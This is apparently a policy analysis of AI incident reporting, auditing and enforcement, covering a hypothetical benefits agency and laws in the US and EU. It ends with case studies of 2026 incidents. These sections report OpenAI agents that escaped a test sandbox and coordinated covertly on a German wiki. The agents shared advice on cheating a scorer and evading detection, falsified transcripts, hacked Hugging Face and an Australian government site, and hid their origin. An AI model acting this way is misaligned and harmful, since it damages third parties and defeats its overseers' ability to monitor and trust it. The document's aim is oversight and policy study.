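| Stop | Automatic refusals end at 18:00 | Head of claims, or her deputy | To stop them |
| Restart | Version 5.1 returns on Tuesday, after a test that includes the new income statement | Head of quality, outside the claims department | To refuse a restart |
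| Repair | Caseworkers reopen the day's refusals and find about 240 wrongful ones | Head of claims | To pay arrears before the inquiry ends |
| Consequence | The oversight body reviews the case | Head of the oversight body | To suspend the model |

The owner of a step answers for it even if other people do the work. Each step has only one owner because two might each assume the other had acted, as the policy and legal teams did in Australia. The owner also needs enough authority to carry out her decision without phoning anyone, even at eight in the evening. From December 2027, Article 26 of the EU's AI Act will require something similar of deployers, who must assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

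The head of claims can stop the refusals but can't restart them, because a growing backlog of undecided claims gives her a reason to restart too early. The head of quality decides when to restart because he has no backlog. He may be too cautious, but caseworkers can decide claims by hand while they wait.

### When three organisations each hold part of the record

The fault would be harder to trace if the software company had built its screening system on a general-purpose model from another firm, the model supplier, because the records would be split among three organizations. The agency would hold the claims, the refusals and the letters. The software company would hold its test reports and the instructions it wrote for the model. The model supplier would hold the weights and their change history.

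Each organisation could give an honest account that clears itself. The agency ran the system according to the manual. The software company tested the update, which passed, but the test contained no income statements of the new type. The model supplier never promised that its model could read that form. To find the cause, an investigator has to run the same claim through the old and new versions with the old and new instructions, which requires material from all three organisations.

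The agency can ask for this material in its contract with the software company. The contract could require notice before every change, including changes to the underlying model, and delivery of the relevant records within a day of a Class 2 incident. But the agency has no contract with the model supplier, so the software company must obtain the same rights from the supplier and pass them on. Article 25 of the AI Act will require the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to set out in writing what information and technical access the provider needs. Under the same article, a deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the provider's duties. If the agency rewrote the model's instructions, all three might disagree about which of them was the provider.

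A refused claimant shouldn't have to wait for that argument to be settled. The agency made the decision about her income and can pay her, so it should answer to her regardless of who caused the fault, and recover the cost from the software company later. This can be unfair to an agency that couldn't have prevented the fault, but the agency, unlike the claimant, chose the system and negotiated the contract.

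### Who checks, and what can they see?

Audits and inspections differ mainly in who controls them. The table shows the usual arrangements.

| | Internal audit | Outside audit | Government inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the checker | The organisation, ideally through its board | The organisation, unless a law or customer decides | The authority |
| Who pays | The organisation | The organisation | Taxpayers, or the industry through fees |
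| What the checker may see | In principle everything | What the contract allows | What the law lets it demand |
| What the public learns | Usually nothing | Often a certificate or summary | Often the penalties and main findings |

Internal auditors know the system and can examine it at any time, but their employer can dismiss or ignore them. They should therefore report to the board, or at the agency to the director, rather than to the head of claims. An outside auditor has less to fear from the agency's managers but may want the agency to renew its contract. Experiments with pollution auditors in India suggest that this incentive matters. The agency could pay into a fund and let the oversight body choose the auditor.

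Government inspectors don't depend on the agency for money, and a law can give them access that no company would grant in a contract. The AI Act will let national authorities see the documentation, training data and test data of high-risk systems. They will also be able to get the source code if they need it to assess the system and other checks have proved insufficient. But there are usually few inspectors, and they often arrive after the harm has happened.

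An auditor's access limits what she can conclude. If she sees only documents, she can tell whether the agency has a rule. If she also sees the logs, she can tell whether staff followed it, as long as nobody else chose which logs she saw. If she can submit her own claims to the model, she can find faults that no one has recorded, and if she has the versions from before and after the update, she can tell whether the update caused them.

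These levels of access correspond to different kinds of audit, and an organisation can pass one and fail another. Suppose the software company has a written procedure for testing each update on every accepted document type.

- An auditor who checks that the procedure exists finds a signed document, and the company passes.
- An auditor who checks whether staff followed it picks five of the year's 20 updates and reads their test reports. If October's update was the only one with an incomplete test, she has a 25% chance of picking it.
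- An auditor who tests the system itself draws 59 claims at random from the Monday and has caseworkers decide them afresh. With 5% of claims wrongly refused, she has a 95% chance of finding at least one.

Testing the system would take a caseworker about five hours at five minutes a claim, probably less than reading the documents carefully. The test can't replace the documents, though, because a clean result is little guide to how the system will behave after its next update. The agency needs both, but if it could do only one soon after an update, it should test the system.

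### The White House Accord

In the United States, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have promised to set up internal and outside audits by the end of December 2026 to carry out the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the voluntary agreement from September. Mascellino describes its four layers, none of which is a government inspector: internal controls on models during training and use, an internal team that checks the controls, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a committee of independent directors that receives reports from the others.

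The Accord contained no dates. On 3 December, the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on some, according to a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026) lists them in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

| What each company promised | Deadline |
|---|---|
| An in-house team that watches over the safety of its models | End of 2026 |
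| A contract with an outside auditor | End of 2026 |
| A public plan, with a timetable, for technical safety controls | End of 2026 |
| Minimum internal standards for those controls | End of January 2027 |
| A compliance review by a committee of independent directors, though only as an aim | End of January 2027 |

The dates are an improvement on the September text because anyone can check whether a company has named an auditor by December 31. But they cover only the start of the work, and as Stan points out, the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The auditors may also begin a month before the standards for the controls exist. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US advocacy group, told CIO Dive that safety audits are most effective with a defined set of expectations to audit against.

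The wording leaves the companies a lot of room. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes the clause on outside auditors, who are to assess whether controls and monitoring are "operating as intended". Auditors therefore have to see the controls in use, not just check that a procedure exists. But the company decides what it intends, so a monitor designed to catch only the crudest hacking attempts would pass if it caught those.

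The internal team has a related problem, since it must both check the controls and ensure that faults are fixed. A team that supervised a repair isn't the best judge of whether it worked. The board committee could correct for this by having the outside auditor retest every repair. Neither the four layers nor the December dates require a company to publish its auditor's findings.

Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up part of the Accord's message to the companies as "police yourselves". That describes enforcement fairly, because no public body can penalise a company for missing a date. The Accord may still matter later, because its text says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, and by then legislators would have some experience of which audits were feasible.

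### Verification in California

California already has a law, SB 53, but finding out whether companies obey it is difficult. The law follows the "trust but verify" approach of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the governor commissioned. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains who does what under this approach. The state trusts developers to design their own risk management, because they have most of the expertise, and to disclose the evidence for it. Government bodies then verify the developers' claims.

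The law is much more detailed about disclosure than about verification. *California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) requires a large frontier developer to explain how it uses outside assessors and how far they were involved in assessing each new model, but doesn't require it to use any. The developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks from using its models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. The office also reviews incident reports, but the Act gives it no power to inspect a developer or test a model.

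The public sees even less. Developers may redact their published documents to protect trade secrets or security, but they must describe what kind of material they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. From January 2027, the office will publish a yearly incident report containing only anonymous, combined figures, so a reader might be unable to tell whether, for example, three incidents all came from one company.

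Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) warns that without a firm requirement for outside verification, the state might enforce the law only in "fairly egregious" cases. The group advocates a stricter national law, but its reasoning is sound. If a developer skips a test it promised in its framework, the state has nothing to check the developer's summary against unless an employee speaks up.

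Singer and colleagues are more favourable. They argue that AI changes so fast that detailed rules could entrench bad policy, while waiting could leave society exposed, and that a law that produces evidence is a sensible way to avoid both problems. They still conclude that California will need to strengthen its capacity for evaluations and make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents. They also identify choices the state must make early, including how detailed developers' frameworks should be and how to sort incident reports by urgency. Other governments may copy these choices, since New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks.

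The report also shows that a state that wants independent auditors will be recruiting from the same small pool of qualified people as the companies. One member of its writing group has since joined Anthropic, another has joined the Office of Emergency Services, and a member of its advisory group is now at OpenAI. The report discloses these moves, and they don't make its analysis wrong.

Two laws that California's governor signed on 9 September 2026 are meant to create more auditors. SB 813, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets up "independent verification organizations" to assess AI systems. The office of its sponsor, Sen. Jerry McNerney, describes the framework as voluntary. AB 1405 requires the state to open a register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), from that date unregistered people may not carry out "covered"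 audits, meaning assessments of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. Until then, the register won't stop an unqualified firm from selling such an audit.

The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both laws because a separate Californian regime could conflict with national and international standards still in development. OpenAI supported them but would prefer Congress to require independent assessments nationwide. The alliance has a point about duplication, since a company might have to pay for several audits of the same controls. States could avoid this by accepting one another's audits, which is easier once at least one state has defined who may conduct them.

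### Penalties and powers

The maximum fines in Europe are much larger than those in the US.

| Rule | Who can act | Maximum fine | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Attorney General, through a lawsuit | $1 million per violation | Applies |
| New York, RAISE Act | Attorney General, who can seek fines, and the Department of Financial Services | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | From 1 January 2027 |
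| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | European Commission | €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher | Applies |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Mainly national authorities | The same, but whichever is lower for small companies | From December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, banned uses | Mainly national authorities | €35 million or 7%, with the same exception | Applies |
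| White House Accord | Nobody | None | Voluntary |

California can fine a large developer for failing to publish or send a required document, making a misleading statement about its risks, failing to report an incident, or breaking its own framework. "Large" means annual revenue above $500 million. For a company just over that line, a $1 million fine equals about 17 and a half hours of revenue, while a fine of 3% of turnover would be $15 million. Fines for several violations could add up, but a single $1 million fine would have little effect on a company of this size.

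SB 53 also leaves a gap for smaller companies. It requires every frontier developer to report critical incidents, but its clause on fines covers only large developers. A start-up that trained a frontier model and hid an incident would break the law without risking a fine under that clause.

Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that an amendment cut New York's fines to a tenth of the original $10 million and $30 million and adopted California's revenue threshold. AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026* also lists a penalty of $1,000 a day for failing to file disclosures, so a company would take almost three years to owe $1 million. New York's regulator may matter more than its fines. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the Department of Financial Services' rulemaking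 and enforcement authority as broad, so the department could write more exact requirements than the legislature did.

The power to stop a system usually protects people more than a fine does. The European Commission can demand information about a general-purpose model, evaluate the model directly or through experts, and require its provider to restrict or withdraw it. National authorities will be able to order a high-risk system off the market. SB 53 gives no official the power to stop a system. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that the Office of Emergency Services has no clear way to make a company change its behaviour, and that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to step in unless someone has broken the law.

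Neither state law would apply to the benefits case. In the EU, an authority could fine the software company once the high-risk duties apply, but each member state decides how far authorities may fine public bodies such as the agency. A fine on the agency would come out of public money, perhaps from the budget that pays benefits. An order to suspend the model and pay arrears would help the claimants more than a fine.

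### Does punishment discourage candour?

Some organisations ignore their duties when there are no sanctions, as the Australian department did with its safeguards framework. But sanctions also have a drawback, because people who expect punishment hide their mistakes. A simplified calculation shows how these two effects interact.

Suppose that a company would lose L in business if it reported an incident, and the same amount if someone else exposed it. It faces an additional fine F for hiding the incident, and the chance of exposure is q. If the company cares only about money, it reports when

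q(L + F) > L, which means F > L(1 − q)/q.

With L at $5 million and a 10% chance of exposure, the fine for hiding has to exceed $45 million. With a 50% chance, it only has to exceed $5 million. Better logs, audits and whistleblower protection make exposure more likely, so much smaller fines can be enough. Now suppose the authority also fines the company $10 million for the incident itself whenever it learns of it. Reporting the incident then costs the company $15 million, and at a 50% chance of exposure the fine for hiding also has to exceed $15 million.

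Real companies aren't this calculating, and they usually lose more business from an exposed cover-up than from an honest report. But the calculation is still a reason to punish concealment more severely than the original mistake. SB 53 does this only partly. It allows a fine for failing to report an incident, but not for the incident itself. However, a report may reveal that the company broke its own framework, which carries the same maximum fine, and the Act doesn't forbid the Attorney General from using the report as evidence. Fines for breaking a framework also give developers a reason to write vague ones, which are harder to enforce.

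Removing sanctions would solve neither problem, since a company could still hide incidents to protect its business. It would also be unjust to people harmed by recklessness. Deciding in advance which admissions will go unpunished is more practical.

### Safe harbours and whistleblowers

A safe harbour is a promise not to punish someone who meets stated conditions. In a well-known example from US aviation, pilots send confidential reports of mistakes to NASA, which has no power to punish them. If a pilot reports an unintentional violation within ten days, the aviation regulator will generally not fine her or suspend her licence, even if it learns of the violation another way. The protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes.

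The agency could make a similar promise to its caseworkers. A caseworker who admits within a week that she confirmed a batch of refusals without reading them would face no discipline, unless she did so deliberately or had falsified a record. The agency would still have to reopen the claims and pay any arrears, because a safe harbour should remove only the punishment. The promise may occasionally protect a careless employee, but without it the agency might never learn about the batch. EU law gives organisations weaker protection. An authority that sets a fine under the AI Act must consider whether the company reported the violation itself and how well it cooperated, so candour may reduce the fine but doesn't rule it out.

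Outside researchers need a different kind of safe harbour. A researcher who tries to make a chatbot reveal another person's data may violate its terms of use, even if she is doing it to warn the company. The Verge's *California is trying to regulate its AI giants* reports that the California policy report called for outside evaluations and a safe harbour for the researchers who conduct them. SB 53 doesn't include one. A workable safe harbour would need limits. For example, it could require researchers to stop once they have demonstrated a flaw, keep no personal data and give the company time to fix the flaw.

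Whistleblower protection helps when a company doesn't want its problems known. Under SB 53, frontier developers may not retaliate against employees responsible for managing critical safety risks who warn the authorities of a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, update each person who uses it every month, and tell their directors about reports every quarter, except for any director accused in a report. If an employee shows that her warning probably contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

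The Institute for Law & AI finds several weaknesses in SB 53's whistleblower protections. It is unclear which employees count as responsible for critical safety risks, though California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports a violation of SB 53. SB 53's own protections exclude contractors and outside evaluators, who often do the safety testing. An employee who foresees 49 deaths may also be unprotected, because a catastrophic risk must threaten more than 50 people or $1 billion in damage. The state can fine a company at most $10,000 for retaliation, compared with $1 million for other violations of SB 53. A dismissed employee can also sue for damages, which is probably the stronger deterrent.

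At the benefits agency, the most useful whistleblower might be a tester at the software company who knew that nobody had tested the software with the new income statement. SB 53 wouldn't protect her, since her employer isn't a frontier developer. The agency's contract could give her a direct line to the oversight body and forbid the company from punishing her for using it.

### Separating investigators from enforcers

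Even with a safe harbour, witnesses will be guarded if the person asking questions can also fine them. US transport assigns investigation and enforcement to separate bodies for this reason. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes and recommends changes but can't fine anyone, and federal law keeps its reports out of lawsuits for damages. Regulators and prosecutors can still act on evidence they gather themselves.

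AI law only partly separates receiving incident reports from enforcement. In California, developers send incident reports to the Office of Emergency Services and the Attorney General brings lawsuits, but the office may forward reports to other state agencies. In the EU, the Commission's AI Office receives reports about the most capable general-purpose models, and the Commission can fine their developers. A company will probably have its lawyers review a report before sending it to the AI Office, which may delay the report and make it less frank.

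Separating investigation from enforcement costs money, since two teams have to study the same failure. Investigators who have no power to compel evidence can also end up depending on the company's goodwill. The oversight body could give its investigators the right to demand logs and interviews but bar them from passing on what witnesses told them. Its enforcement staff would work from the logs alone. For the October update, the logs would show which version refused the claims, when the alarm went off and whether the head of claims stopped the refusals within four hours. Investigators would need the interviews to learn why nobody tested the new form.

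## How did these arrangements perform in the incidents of 2026?

Between May and July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was training or testing filled a German wiki with messages to one another, broke into an Australian government website and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI had monitoring software, logs and staff on call, and laws in California and the EU already required developers to report some incidents. Yet the company took nine days to recognise its agents' part in the Hugging Face attack and up to 54 to find the Australian break-in. Outsiders revealed the agents' messages on the wiki before OpenAI mentioned them.

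Other developers have had similar problems. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta have acknowledged that their models hacked real systems during testing. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* cites 44 incidents of agents acting against their users' intentions, which METR collected from major developers. The three OpenAI cases are the most useful here because many of their dates are public.

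### The breach of Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could find and exploit software flaws. The models worked as agents in an environment intended to keep them off the internet and apart from one another, and OpenAI had switched off some safeguards so that the test would reveal their full abilities. METR counted roughly 1,200 agents that communicated through an unauthorised message board, about 700 of which took part in an attack on Hugging Face, which runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. Between 11 and 13 July, the attacking agents ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private collections of code.

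METR concluded that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) partly blames tasks that may have had no solution. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that came up on the message board were among those 198. A rule that every task must have a known solution would be easy to audit, but it would exclude some hard tasks that a strong model might solve.

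OpenAI had several warnings before it understood what was happening.

| Date | Warning | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | Leaders who handle the 5 July incident are unaware of the board's significance |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flags suspicious network activity, which responders trace to the test and a message board | On-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
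| 5 July | After an outage, responders find that someone has taken administrator control of an internal service | OpenAI takes the service offline, closes the known gaps and resumes cyber tests on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that it has suffered a breach | OpenAI contacts it the next day as a customer, to ask about its own data |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool flags unusual activity again | Staff begin stopping the tests and make the connection with Hugging Face on 20 July |

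In the benefits agency example, most of the harm happened before the first alarm. At OpenAI, an alarm went off two weeks before the attack, and staff correctly traced it to the test, but no rule required them to stop. On the agency's severity scale, the June event would have scored 1 for actual harm but perhaps 4 or 5 for potential harm and capability. Under the worst-score method, it would have been Class 1 or 2, serious enough for someone to halt the test before anything went wrong outside OpenAI.

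The advice of 27 June looks worse in hindsight than it would have at the time, because the test was supposed to make models hack, and signs of hacking would have alarmed staff less than in an ordinary office. The decision to resume on 7 July is harder to defend, because responders had just found an internal service under someone else's control. A day later the agents had a new message board and internet access. OpenAI concedes in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

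OpenAI has since reversed the default and now expects on-call teams to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is a false positive. The June alert would probably have led to a pause under this rule, since staff had already confirmed that the activity was real. OpenAI also says its current monitoring of models' written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That may be true, but a monitor that a company has improved after studying an incident should do well on that incident, so its success there is weaker evidence of how it would perform in the next one.

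#### What the records allowed

OpenAI and Hugging Face identified the attacker from their records. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face login credentials among files that its agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials while responding to the incident, and its investigation had found the name of an OpenAI server. By then, according to The Decoder, Hugging Face had contacted the FBI. In its forensic analysis, Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days.

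OpenAI's report gives a fairly full sequence of events from April to late July. But Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that OpenAI's report omits the instructions the company gave the agents and contains less technical evidence than Hugging Face's. Without the instructions, an outsider can't judge how much they contributed to the agents' persistence.

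OpenAI also invited two METR employees and one from Redwood Research to investigate. It first planned a two-day visit, then invited them back twice, for a total of six days on site. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, quote the Redwood investigator, Ryan Greenblatt, as writing that the team's understanding "shifted greatly" on the last visit, when it obtained much more complete data.

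OpenAI limited the inquiry to the period from 26 June to 13 July. That period included the June alert, but nearly all the transcripts the investigators reviewed dated from 7 July or later. The scope excluded OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs, the earlier incidents in training, and the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's systems. The investigators could therefore explain a great deal about how the agents behaved, even though the agents had falsified parts of some transcripts. They could explain very little about why people at OpenAI let the test continue, which matters more to anyone writing an operational standard.

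OpenAI could also redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the inquiry. It limited METR to 30 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in METR's private report. METR states that, except where its report notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing else important to METR's conclusions, but readers cannot verify this. METR also says that it depends on good relations with AI companies and worried that its report might discourage other developers from inviting investigators. It acknowledges that this affected some judgement calls during editing but stands by its findings.

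Critics consider these conditions incompatible with independence. David Krueger of the University of Montreal told Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, that METR's access was "entirely at OpenAI's discretion". METR's own proposal for such investigations, as The Decoder describes it, would let investigators run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data, over weeks or months if necessary. In this case the investigators got many transcripts and spoke with staff but, according to Jackson and Ford, had no access to the unreleased model behind 95% of the agents. However, no law required OpenAI to give outside investigators any access. Hugging Face could report what the agents did to its own systems, but without the inquiry the public would have only OpenAI's account of the agents' reasoning.

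#### How it was classed and who was told

Once OpenAI had made the connection, it treated the breach as a security incident, informed Hugging Face the same day and told the public on 21 July. For comparison, the EU's Code of Practice allows five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach to the authorities.

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* reports that California officials said the breach fell below the threshold for mandatory reporting. The attack didn't kill or injure anyone and wasn't a catastrophe, so the only SB 53 clause that might apply is the one on models that deceive their developers. A lawyer could argue that falsified transcripts meet part of that clause, but would also have to show a materially higher catastrophic risk. The officials' reading is defensible, but it means that California's main AI safety law didn't require a Californian developer to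 report that hundreds of its agents had attacked another company.

OpenAI did notify the EU's AI Office. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that the breach was reportable under the AI Act but that future incidents may not be. This is plausible because the Act's definition of a serious incident depends on harm. In this case, the agents broke into Hugging Face's servers. If they had escaped in the same way but found nothing they could break into, OpenAI's controls would have failed just as badly, but the company could have argued that there was no serious incident to report.

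Some consequences followed without a report under SB 53. Axios reports that Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in August. According to The Next Web, 15 states demanded the preservation of evidence, and California's attorney general is reportedly investigating. But all of this came after OpenAI's own public disclosure, so the officials were relying on it.

### The German wiki

DseWiki is a German website for programmers that anyone can edit, and it had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. OpenAI's agents began using it as a message board on 24 May. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that the agents made roughly 18,000 posts, about 17,000 of them on DseWiki and the rest on other sites. They shared answers to their tasks and advice on cheating and avoiding detection. When a moderator began deleting pages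 in June, the agents created backups.

The moderator was the first person known to have noticed. Visitors from OpenAI network addresses in San Francisco first appeared on 21 June, and the posts stopped the next day. This suggests that someone at OpenAI knew by then, though it doesn't prove what they understood or whom they told. Seetharaman and Satter, in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, reported on 4 September that company officials had learned of the incident weeks earlier and kept it quiet while they dealt with Hugging Face. OpenAI's public statement didn't give a date.

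The best evidence came from records outside OpenAI's control. Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective rebuilt the deleted pages from the wiki's edit history. They found that 98.5% of the edits came from Microsoft's cloud service, which OpenAI sometimes uses, and that about half of the account names suggested a link with OpenAI. These records showed what the agents had posted and when, but only OpenAI's internal records could show who at the company knew.

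OpenAI classed the episode as misalignment, which it said it had historically treated as a research question and reported in research publications. It added that the wiki resembled behaviour it had already documented there. This explanation is partly persuasive, because nobody appears to have lost money or private data, and The Next Web agrees that the episode differs from the Hugging Face case. But research findings don't normally leave an outsider with thousands of pages to clean up. OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026), an entry in its automated incident monitor, instead labels the episode an incident because it harmed property and disrupted an online community. The entry dates the episode to 2024, two years too early, so its label also deserves some caution.

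The public learned of the wiki on 4 September, 74 days after the posts stopped, and OpenAI confirmed it the next day. On 7 September the European Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed a report, and it later questioned both OpenAI and Anthropic. In the United States, two members of Congress had asked OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach whether it knew of similar cases, and one of them, Pat Ryan, said the company had refused to answer. The Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) then sent a letter that requested a list of all such incidents and asked whether OpenAI had restricted what METR and Redwood could see. Because the members of Congress could only write letters, they depended on OpenAI's willingness to reply.

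Seetharaman and Satter also report, citing four people familiar with the matter, that others at OpenAI, including legal advisers, resisted attempts to widen the internal investigation. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged an investigation. Outsiders can't settle this dispute without internal records, and METR's inquiry didn't cover the wiki.

### The Medicare portal

On 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending in Australia broke into a Services Australia statistics website after failing to get non-public data from another government body. Mitchell (2026), in *Experts urge tighter AI controls after Medicare breach*, reports that the agent reached aggregate health statistics and file names. OpenAI found no sign that the agent had accessed patients' personal details.

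Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the rest from emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament. These records let us break down the 92 days before the news reached the prime minister's office.

| Stage | Dates | Days |
|---|---|---|
| The breach goes unrecognised at OpenAI | 19 June to 12 August, at the latest | Up to 54 |
| OpenAI knows but hasn't told Australia | 12 August to 10 September | At least 29 |
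| Services Australia knows but the prime minister's office doesn't | 10 to 19 September | 9 |

OpenAI's security team eventually found the breach while reviewing records of billions of old training and test runs, which would have been impossible if the company had deleted those records after a month. The published timeline includes no alarm at Services Australia before OpenAI's email arrived.

The 29-day delay is the hardest part to justify. Searching billions of runs takes time, but a first notice with the website and the date could have gone out in August. OpenAI's disclosure framework, published six days after the email, might not have helped, because complex cases involving other organisations can go on a track with no fixed time limit.

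The way OpenAI classed the incident may have caused further delay. Its email described a "security vulnerability" and went to an address where the public can report weaknesses. Nobody at Services Australia saw it for almost 36 hours. Staff then treated it as a possible fault in a website and took until 15 September to confirm it. A call to a named security officer, saying that an OpenAI agent had broken in, would probably have reached senior people sooner.

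On 24 September, Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026) reported Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's public complaint that the company had taken too long. In November, Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) quoted him as calling the incident "completely unacceptable" but describing its direct implications as minor. Those two judgements are compatible if actual and potential harm are scored separately. The government now plans a regulator that could penalise AI companies for failing to notify it "rapidly", but compliance can't be tested until that word is replaced with a specific deadline.

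### Which link failed?

| | Hugging Face | German wiki | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the harmful activity | 11 July | 24 May | 19 June |
| OpenAI recognised it | 20 July | Some staff probably by 21 June; officials weeks before 4 September | By 12 August |
| Victim heard from OpenAI | 20 July | Unknown | 10 September |
| Public learned of OpenAI's role | 21 July, from OpenAI | 4 September, from outsiders | September |
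| OpenAI's description | Security incident | Misalignment, a research matter | Security vulnerability |
| Main link that failed | Trigger: warnings led to no duty to stop | Requirement: no rule defined such behaviour as reportable | Deadline: nothing limited the wait before telling the victim |

None of the three cases had a named owner. Between late May and 5 July, OpenAI staff came across the first message board, the activity behind the June alert, the takeover of an internal service and probably the wiki. At least three of these involved agents passing messages through unapproved channels. One person who received every such report might have seen a pattern that no single team could see. OpenAI seems to agree, because it plans to centralise incident response, define which behaviours require escalation and specify who may pause a test. It also observes that new agent behaviour doesn't always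 fit the usual categories of safety or security, which fairly describes what happened to the wiki.

The arrangements worked best at providing evidence. In every case, someone could eventually reconstruct much of what the agents had done, but the records were more useful for explaining the harm afterwards than for stopping it.

### Would basic security have been enough?

One response to these incidents is that ordinary computer security matters more than better reporting. Mitchell describes calls from security experts for tighter controls after the Medicare breach. The security industry has an interest in this view because it sells such controls, but OpenAI's report supports much of it. Many of OpenAI's research jobs shared one credential for an internal service. The agents also used credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed on the internet, and later a software flaw that was already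 public. Using separate credentials, replacing exposed ones promptly and updating software faster would have removed these opportunities.

The Australian side had weaknesses too. Weeks before the breach, the government advised agencies to fix long-neglected security basics and said they didn't need the most advanced AI models to protect themselves, according to iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI*. In 2024, Australia's national audit office found Services Australia's arrangements for managing cyber incidents "partly effective", Information Age reported. The agency agreed to all 10 recommendations addressed to it.

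Basic controls would probably have prevented much of this, but not all of it. The agents found several flaws that nobody had known about, so no updates existed to fix them. OpenAI's answer is to use several independent barriers, so that one flaw isn't enough for a breach. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company concluded the breach was as much a failure of alignment as of security, and Axios reports that training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting results by unintended methods. Better passwords also wouldn't have kept agents with internet access off a wiki that anyone may edit, or shortened the 29 days that OpenAI waited before it wrote to Services Australia.

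### GovAI's seven recommendations

In September, the research organisation GovAI published a policy brief on incident reporting. According to the brief, the public learned of the recent incidents from independent researchers, AI companies, victims and government evaluators. That list does not include mandatory reports. The table tests the brief's recommendations against the three cases.

| Recommendation | What the cases suggest |
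|---|---|
| Include near misses in mandatory reporting | Useful if fast. OpenAI discovered the takeover of its internal service on 5 July, six days before the attack |
| Cover training, testing and internal use | Essential. All three incidents happened there |
| Require independent investigations of serious cases | Strong support. OpenAI excluded its own response from METR's inquiry |
| Make it easier to trace agents to their operator | Strong support. The wiki's moderator could have contacted OpenAI in June |
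| Specify which data developers must preserve | Strong support. Old records revealed the Medicare breach |
| Try out safe harbours for early, candid reports | Plausible but untested. Outsiders don't know why OpenAI delayed |
| Require plans to fix failures, check them and share the lessons | Strong support. The message board returned a day after tests resumed |

Near misses are the hardest to write a workable rule for. Reporting the events of 5 July would have helped only if the deadline had been a day or two and the authority had acted at once. A 15-day deadline would have expired a week after the attack ended. A broad reporting duty could also produce more reports than anyone could read. If a developer reviewed a billion runs and one in a million contained a near miss, it would have 1,000 to report. The rule would need a narrow trigger, such as an agent gaining administrator control or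 unauthorised internet access, and would need to group related runs in one report.

OpenAI's main defence of its products supports the second recommendation. The company points out that the models in the Hugging Face test lacked the safeguards of its public products. In preliminary experiments, adding a product's standard software and instructions reduced the models' tendency to attack computer systems outside their task by a factor of more than 100. This should reassure customers, but it offers much less to Hugging Face and Services Australia, which were not using the agents that broke into their systems. The result also suggests that internal runs need reporting rules at least as strict as those for released models.

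Tracing agents is harder than the recommendation implies. Some of the wiki's agents gave themselves names that pointed to OpenAI, but others discussed tools for hiding their origin. A label is of little use if the agent can remove it, so the developer would have to attach it to the network connection, where the agent can't reach it.

None of the seven recommendations addresses the failure of 27 June, when staff had an accurate alert but no duty to stop. Even a fast incident report cannot replace an internal rule like OpenAI's new 30-minute limit. The recommendations also don't cover who receives the reports. A government needs a staffed contact point before it sets a deadline for developers, because otherwise a report sent within 24 hours could go unread for another 36.

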